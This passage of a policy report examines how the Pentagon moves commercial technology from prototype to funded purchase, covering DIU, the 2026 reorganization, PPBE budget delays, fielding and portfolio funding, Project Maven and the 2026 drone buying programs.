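A year after the report, Flagg and four co-authors returned to the subject in a study sponsored by the Pentagon's acquisition office. *The Nature of the Defense Innovation Problem* (Flagg, Nadolski and colleagues, 2022) is based on a literature review and anonymous interviews, mostly with people from the Pentagon. It gives the number of interviewees as "over 25" in one place and "approximately 20" in another. It groups the answers into themes but rarely indicates how many people held a given view, so it is more useful for finding explanations than for judging how widely they were shared.

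Flagg and her co-authors concluded that outreach did not appear to be the fundamental problem. The Pentagon had kept opening offices to find technology, apparently assuming that a good product would then get through requirements, budgeting and procurement without help. "Ending Innovation Tourism" made a similar argument in 2021. They also kept the earlier emphasis on leadership and careers. Officials who are penalized for failure and promoted for keeping programs stable will not take risks, whatever their leaders say about innovation.

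The main change concerns prototypes that nobody buys. In 2021, Flagg and Corrigan wanted more commercial technology to reach programs of record. Flagg and her co-authors were more selective in the 2022 study, since many products impress visitors but give troops no real advantage. They wrote that when such a project dies in the "valley of death" (the gap between a prototype and a funded program), the Pentagon should celebrate, provided someone records why it ended. On this view, a low transition rate may reflect good judgment.

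Flagg and Corrigan wanted records kept because old ideas can become useful later. Inventors patented the main methods of advanced manufacturing in the 1980s, but the military could make little use of them until materials and computing improved. Also, people in the Pentagon change jobs every few years and take what they have learned with them. The database that Flagg and Corrigan proposed in 2021 was mostly a guide to what companies could offer. The 2022 version would also hold the results of experiments, including failures and comments from troops.

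The experiments would take place in permanent organizations whose heads reported to leaders with the authority to move money. Troops there would try out new and old equipment against "red teams," who play the enemy and keep adapting. The closest existing model in the study is the Army's Rapid Capabilities and Critical Technologies Office, which delivered four prototypes of a vehicle-mounted laser in 2022. Every quarter, the office gathers the people whose support a new weapon will need, such as those responsible for training and maintenance, and they report to senior generals, so the Army can start preparing to use a weapon before the prototype is finished. But in the laser project, only one vendor made it through the range trials, and its costs then "began to balloon."

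The study's other example shows how an office can share its findings without a database. The Army asked for small drones, DIU helped test several, and the Army chose one. DIU then got the models the Army didn't choose, which had passed the same security checks, into the federal purchasing catalog. Other agencies didn't have to research the market because DIU had already done so.

Flagg and colleagues called full progress "likely a 20-year problem," whereas the 2021 report listed things to do at once. They also trusted procedures less. They warned that officials work to whatever their superiors measure, which is a good reason to worry about a "use it or explain" rule. They suggested testing new policies in simulations and small pilots first, and a few program offices could try out the rule this way. The two approaches complement each other. In the radar example, the manager could learn from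 the database that the software works, but only experiments with sailors would show whether the ship needs it.

The Hudson Institute has since listed Flagg as a fellow of the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, the university partnership that produced the 2022 study.

### The 2026 reorganization and DIU's place in it

The January 2026 memo put six organizations under the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, who holds the research post that DIU reported to in 2018. The six include DIU, the research agency DARPA, and the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new uses for existing weapons. Hegseth abolished three coordinating bodies, including the two that were supposed to receive the problems DICE could not solve. An action group under Michael replaced them. The memo does not mention DICE.

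Some of the memo closely resembles Flagg and Corrigan's argument. Hegseth wrote that acquisition organizations must stop treating innovation as "someone else's job" and that program offices "own the last mile." The memo assigns each organization a purpose, and DIU's is to get commercial products adopted. Michael must review each organization's strategy and projects every year. But the memo sets no numerical targets. Field (2026), in *Will These Four Defense Innovation Reforms Improve Industry’s Lot?*, criticized the January reforms for failing to define clear benchmarks, which the two goals of 2021 also lacked.

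Accounts differ on who oversees DIU. Michael (2026) told Congress in May that Hegseth had realigned DIU "under my leadership." DefenseScoop's *‘Accelerate like hell’* (2026) reported in January that the director would continue to report directly to the secretary. In October an unnamed official told Vincent that DIU was "in the same place" as before and that Travis Metz, the acting director, reported to Hegseth.

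The memo largely reconciles these accounts. It makes Michael responsible for supervising DIU's administration, strategy, planning and budgets, subject to the powers that the law gives DIU's director. By law, Metz answers to the secretary and can go to him without asking Michael, but DIU has to work through Michael on money and plans. Only Congress can remove the direct line to the secretary, but Breaking Defense judged that Hegseth and his deputy were unlikely to side with a director who tried to bypass Michael. In practice, DIU is back under the research leadership that Austin had removed it from.

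Until 2018, a single under secretary oversaw both technology and acquisition. Congress split the post to give technology its own culture, with more freedom to take risks and fail. Legislators were therefore partly responsible for the separation of technology leadership from procurement, which Flagg and Corrigan blamed on the department's leaders. The 2026 memo keeps the two separate.

The technology chief does not fully control research spending either. In its February 2026 audit, GAO found that the office cannot ensure that the services' research budgets match the priorities it sets for the whole department. The office sees only the main totals and usually has less than two weeks to review them. When Congress wanted the services to combine their separate work on alternatives to GPS, the office could not order them to and had to rely on persuasion. Some of its senior specialists learned about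 the services' projects through informal professional contacts, much like the "old-friend networks" that Flagg and Corrigan complained about in 2021.

GAO suggested that Congress give the technology chief "budget certification authority," which a few other Pentagon offices have. The services would have to submit their research budgets early, and the technology chief would judge whether the budgets were adequate. If they were not, Congress would receive a report. The Army, Navy and Air Force objected that this would cause delays, add work and restrict their autonomy.

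The services' objections have some basis in experience. In 2021 the technology chief's office began running a fund for joint experiments. Navy officials told GAO that the office sometimes chose projects that did not match the Navy's priorities. Army officials at first thought the fund was "free money," then learned in fiscal 2024 that the Pentagon would cut their other research funds by the same amount. In 2025 the Pentagon proposed to cancel the fund.

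The Pentagon reorganized four months after GAO sent it the draft in September 2025, but the reorganization memo could not grant the authority GAO proposed, because only Congress can do that. The authority would cover only research budgets, so the Navy would still control the procurement money for a destroyer's radar.

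## Getting from a successful prototype to a funded purchase

The most serious objection to the report appeared the same month, in Acquisition Talk's *The Pentagon’s “innovation tourism” problem isn’t what you might think*. Eric Lofgren, the acquisition analyst behind the blog, thought Flagg and Corrigan had defined the problem well, but read their recommendations as a complaint that officials weren't trying hard enough. He wrote that sharing market intelligence, getting new technology into programs of record and forming consortia were "all things that are people’s job today." And a program manager who learns about a superb product can't do much if there is no money to buy it.

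Lofgren blamed the Pentagon's budgeting process, called Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE). He thought officials had already adapted to its limits about as well as anyone could, so large gains would require changing PPBE itself and the rules on requirements and oversight. He suggested some form of "portfolio funding," which would let an official move money among related programs as opportunities came up.

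Flagg and Corrigan had already conceded much of this. At the end of the report, they call the 60-year-old process poorly suited to commercial innovation and cite a Hudson Institute paper by William Greenwalt and Dan Patt that argues for changing it. Their recommendations were a stopgap until any such change.

Lofgren's objection applies more to purchases that need new money. The radar manager in the earlier example had a funded program and was about to write a solicitation, so better information would have changed what the existing money bought. But if the software passes its tests after the Navy has signed the radar contract, or fits no existing program, someone has to find new money, and the wait depends on the budget calendar.

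### The budget calendar

PPBE begins with planning, when the defense secretary's staff set priorities for the years ahead. In the programming stage, each service turns those priorities into a five-year plan that lists its programs and their costs. The budgeting stage turns the plan's first year into a detailed request, which the president is supposed to send to Congress in early February. Congress decides what to fund, and the fiscal year starts on October 1. In the execution stage, the Pentagon spends the money.

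Suppose the radar software passes its last shipboard test in March 2027. That is too late for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027, because the services will have settled their requests months earlier. The Navy's next chance is fiscal 2029. Its staff would have to get the software into the five-year plan by about the summer of 2027 and defend it in the Pentagon's review that fall. The request would go to Congress in February 2028. If Congress approves it on time, the new budget line opens on October 1, 2028, about 18 months after the test. If the Navy misses the summer deadline, the line opens in October 2029 at the earliest.

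Congress often approves the Pentagon's funding late. Four weeks into fiscal 2027, *FY 2027 Defense Funding* (Daniels, 2026) still listed that funding among the tasks awaiting lawmakers after the midterm elections. When Congress is late, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps existing programs going but normally bars new ones. In fiscal 2025, the military operated under such a resolution for a full year for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

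The budget calendar creates the "valley of death" between a trial and a purchase, even when everyone involved likes the product, because few startups can wait 18 months for an order. Officials can move some money between programs during the year, but above fairly low limits they need approval from the congressional defense committees.

The Navy could avoid the gap, and perhaps save a good startup, by budgeting for the software before the trial ends. But the Pentagon's habit of committing money early has done a lot of damage on large weapons, because it can tie the military to a bad one. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) criticizes a budget process in which officials must secure funding for years ahead before they fully understand whether a program makes sense, then hurry to spend the money so that another program doesn't get it. It would be better to wait for proof and then pay quickly,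 but PPBE makes paying quickly very hard.

### Ways to shorten the wait

If companies competed for a prototype agreement and the prototype succeeded, the Pentagon can give the maker a production contract without a second competition, as GAO explained in its audit of DIU. In the radar example, the Navy could be ready to sign within weeks of the March 2027 test, but it would still have no money. For DIU's undersea vehicle, the wait between prototype and production contract was four years even though the Pentagon had the right to skip a second competition.

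The drawback is that competitors can't offer something better or cheaper once the prototype is finished. A company that ignored a small trial may miss a very large order, which was roughly Oracle's complaint in the cloud-computing case. If the production contract is also an other transaction agreement, the Pentagon gives up much of the usual oversight too.

A fielding fund addresses the funding gap directly. In fiscal 2024 Congress created a budget line for DIU that can pay for development, testing, procurement and changes to production. The line is part of the RDT&E account, but DIU can use it to buy finished equipment, so the report's rule that a research office cannot do a procurement job is no longer strictly true. DIU could use such a fund to buy the first copies of the radar software in the spring of 2027 and keep its maker in business until the Navy's own budget line opened.

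Congress gives up some control with a fielding fund, because it approves the sum before anyone knows what the money will buy. Appropriators tried to compensate by ordering reports from DIU's director, the service secretaries and other senior officials on whether fielding efforts had enough money and coordination. The fund also doesn't oblige the Navy to keep paying. If the Navy never creates its own budget line, the startup gets a larger one-time payment than before but still has no regular customer.

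Portfolio funding, which Lofgren prefers, could remove most of the wait. One official with a single budget for all the Navy's air-defense sensors might move money from a delayed antenna upgrade to the software in April 2027. GAO found that leading companies manage their products similarly. They review each product's business case at least every six months, and they hold back the largest sums until they have validated a design with the minimum features customers need. Then they add money to some products and drop others.

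Congress would lose more control under this arrangement than under the others. Narrow budget lines let members see a program and refuse to fund it. With one broad line, an official could cut funding for a program Congress wanted and tell members afterward. But Congress's detailed control hasn't prevented expensive failures. The Space Force spent more than $7 billion over 13 years on a ground control system for GPS satellites before canceling it in April 2026. Portfolio funding would have made it easier to move money out of that project, but only if the official in charge had been willing to admit it was failing.

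In January 2024, the Atlantic Council's commission on defense innovation, led by former defense secretary Mark Esper and former Air Force secretary Deborah Lee James, recommended both managing money by portfolio and creating a "bridge fund" for proven technologies. The two approaches complement each other because the fund could pay for products that don't belong in any official's portfolio.

### DIU's budget after 2021

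DIU has far more money than it did when Flagg and Corrigan wrote. The table's figures for fiscal 2022 to 2024 come from GAO. The later ones are sums of the DIU lines in the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026).

| Fiscal year | DIU and affiliated bodies | Of which fielding |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $87 million | none |
| 2023 | $185 million | none |
| 2024 | $983 million | $589 million |
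| 2025 | $750 million | $576 million |
| 2026 | $2,684 million | $757 million |
| 2027 (request) | $956 million | $434 million |

The totals include funding for two smaller organizations that DIU absorbed. The National Security Innovation Network connects the military with universities and startups, and National Security Innovation Capital funds young hardware companies. Flagg and Corrigan's $66.9 million for fiscal 2021 covers a different set of accounts, so it can't be used as the first row of this table. In *Appropriators Square Off Over Defense Innovation Reform*, the American Institute of Physics left out the network and reported that DIU's funding rose by $43 million to $112 million in fiscal 2023.

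DIU's funding peak in fiscal 2026 is mostly temporary. About $2.2 billion of that year's money, or 83 percent, came from the 2025 reconciliation law, which was passed under a budget procedure that lets the Senate approve spending with a simple majority, outside the annual appropriations. Under the fiscal 2027 request, DIU's total would fall by nearly two thirds, but its regular annual funding would roughly double, from $461 million to $956 million. The regular funding matters more to a company deciding whether to build a factory. The House Appropriations Committee proposed more than $1.7 billion for DIU and a second fielding fund combined.

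DIU has billions to spend, but its leaders appear to share Flagg and Corrigan's view that a larger budget is not enough. In *Prepared Remarks by Owen West* (2026), West told a House subcommittee in May that DIU would prove its methods worked and then depend on the services to expand them. He called getting commercial technology into the hands of troops "the only measure of transition that matters," which is a stricter standard than counting production contracts, as DIU had been doing.

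### Project Maven

Project Maven, which began as an effort to have AI analyze drone video, got its money early, from people who wanted to use the product. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set it up by memo in April 2017 because analysts could not keep up with the footage. He put it under the Pentagon's intelligence chief rather than DIU, and it received about $70 million for its first year. By December, military analysts were using the first version in the campaign against ISIS.

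The project took much longer to get a permanent place in the budget. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery for the military, took over most of it in 2023. The agency's part became a program of record that November, more than six years after Work's memo. In May 2024 the Army awarded the software company Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines this analysis with other military data for commanders. A year later the Army raised the contract's ceiling to almost $1.3 billion.

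Maven supports Lofgren's argument better than it supports the case for innovation offices. Its first sponsors controlled money and represented the analysts who needed the software, so nobody had to find a buyer after the trial. Its later growth also came from organizations with budgets and a use for the product. But commercial companies did much of the technical work, so someone still had to know the market. Few projects have the deputy secretary's backing, so it's hard to tell from this one case how a startup's radar software would fare with the same funding and a less powerful sponsor.

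Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 makes the mismatch with the budget calendar worse. He wanted the latest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for buying them. If the Pentagon requested a budget line for a particular model, newer ones would replace it long before the money arrived. The Pentagon therefore needs broad budget lines, and contracts under which suppliers provide the current version.

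### The 2025 overhaul

Flagg and Corrigan's forecast of no overhaul within a decade looked doubtful after four years. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered a major change in how the Pentagon buys weapons. He wanted to rebuild the industrial base, give acquisition staff more authority and make the rules more flexible, according to GAO. A separate memo abolished the joint system for developing weapon requirements. Portfolio acquisition executives replaced the program executive officers and had more freedom to make trade-offs among related programs. West testified that the commercial-style solicitations and other transaction agreements that DIU had pioneered became the default for software.

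Congress backed parts of this in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act. One section lets DIU award prize challenges directly. DIU had already launched a $100 million challenge in 2025, with the Navy and a Pentagon working group on autonomy, for software that coordinates autonomous systems. West called the challenge the department's largest ever. Flagg and Corrigan had wanted prime contractors to help fund such challenges.

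It is too early to say whether the overhaul has changed what troops receive. In June 2026, GAO said the Pentagon had started some critical changes. But nearly all the recommendations GAO had made since 2022 on developing weapons in small, tested steps had still not been carried out. Major programs were expected to take more than 12 years to deliver a first usable capability.

The overhaul also left most of PPBE in place. In March 2024, a commission Congress created recommended replacing the process, but the Pentagon still requests money line by line, and Congress still appropriates it each year. A portfolio acquisition executive may now decide within weeks to buy the radar software and then wait until October 2028 to pay for it. Flagg and Corrigan have so far been right about the budget, though they were too pessimistic about acquisition rules.

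The House Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would require DIU to work with the portfolio acquisition executives, who control the programs, to identify their most urgent problems and gaps. As in the 2023 law, the duty to coordinate would fall on DIU and not on the buyers. The draft would also give the Pentagon's technology chief the power over research budgets that GAO had suggested.

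### Drones ordered, funded and delivered

The Pentagon's drone programs of 2026 are the clearest attempt so far to follow a commercial trial with a large order. DIU runs the Drone Dominance Program, which tests cheap attack drones in competitions called Gauntlets. Troops fly and score the drones, and the best companies receive orders. West told Congress that the program had $1.1 billion from the reconciliation law to spend over 18 months. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reported a target of more than 200,000 drones by 2027. If the $1.1 billion had to pay for all of them, the average drone could cost no more than about $5,500.

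The orders came quickly, but deliveries fell behind schedule. After the first Gauntlet ended in March 2026, eleven companies were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. More than five months later, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 ordered, or 60 percent, according to the program's tracking site, which Roblin (2026) cites in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Only three companies had finished, and some of the delivered drones, including some from those three, were still awaiting inspection. Harper put the first round of orders at about 30,000, a figure that may include later additions. The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more after the second Gauntlet.

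Roblin thinks the likely cause was a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that meet US legal restrictions on Chinese components. The program's organizers knew about the shortage and hoped large orders would persuade suppliers to expand. Once money was available, manufacturing replaced budgeting as the main source of delay. Funding was clearly necessary, but Lofgren's argument about money doesn't cover cases where industry can't fill the orders.

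Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), a reprint of a Pentagon announcement, puts the year's deliveries to US forces in the Middle East at more than 25,000 systems, for about $782 million. More than 24,000 of them were defenses against drones. The rest included some 1,300 attack drones and 100 unmanned boats and undersea vehicles. The announcement describes all of these as fielded but doesn't give the number in use. Delivered equipment can go unused. The Army received nearly 10,000 of its augmented-reality headsets, and they are going into storage because they don't meet soldiers' needs, according to GAO.

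The organization behind the Middle East deliveries resembles what Lofgren wanted. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team* that Hegseth gave one manager responsibility for buying drones and defenses against them, and that West took leave from DIU to run the office. Hegseth wrote in a September 2026 memo that the result should be a "repeatable procurement system" rather than any particular drone. Moving an official from leading an innovation office to a buying job is one way to close the gap that Flagg and Corrigan described.

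But drones are the easy case, as Flagg and Corrigan recognized by making an exception for small ones. A company can sell a thousand attack drones without changing a ship's design, while the radar software has to work with the ship's existing computers, pass the Navy's tests and receive updates for decades. A large one-time order would therefore help the software less.

Future drone purchases also depended on money that Congress had not approved. The administration's fiscal 2027 plan allocated more than $70 billion to drones and counter-drone weapons, DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April. The Department of War requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group alone, up from $226 million the year before. About 98 percent of that request was mandatory funding outside annual appropriations. Officials planned to get most of the increase for drones and the industrial base through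 another reconciliation bill, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Details Massive Drone, Industrial Base Investment In FY ‘27* (2026). Congress had not passed one by late October.

Senate appropriators wanted to rely less on such bills. Their draft for fiscal 2027 moved nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time money into the regular annual budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. That sum covers munitions and missile defense, among other things, but the reasoning behind the move also applies to drones. The committee wrote that progress depends on steady, predictable increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve it.
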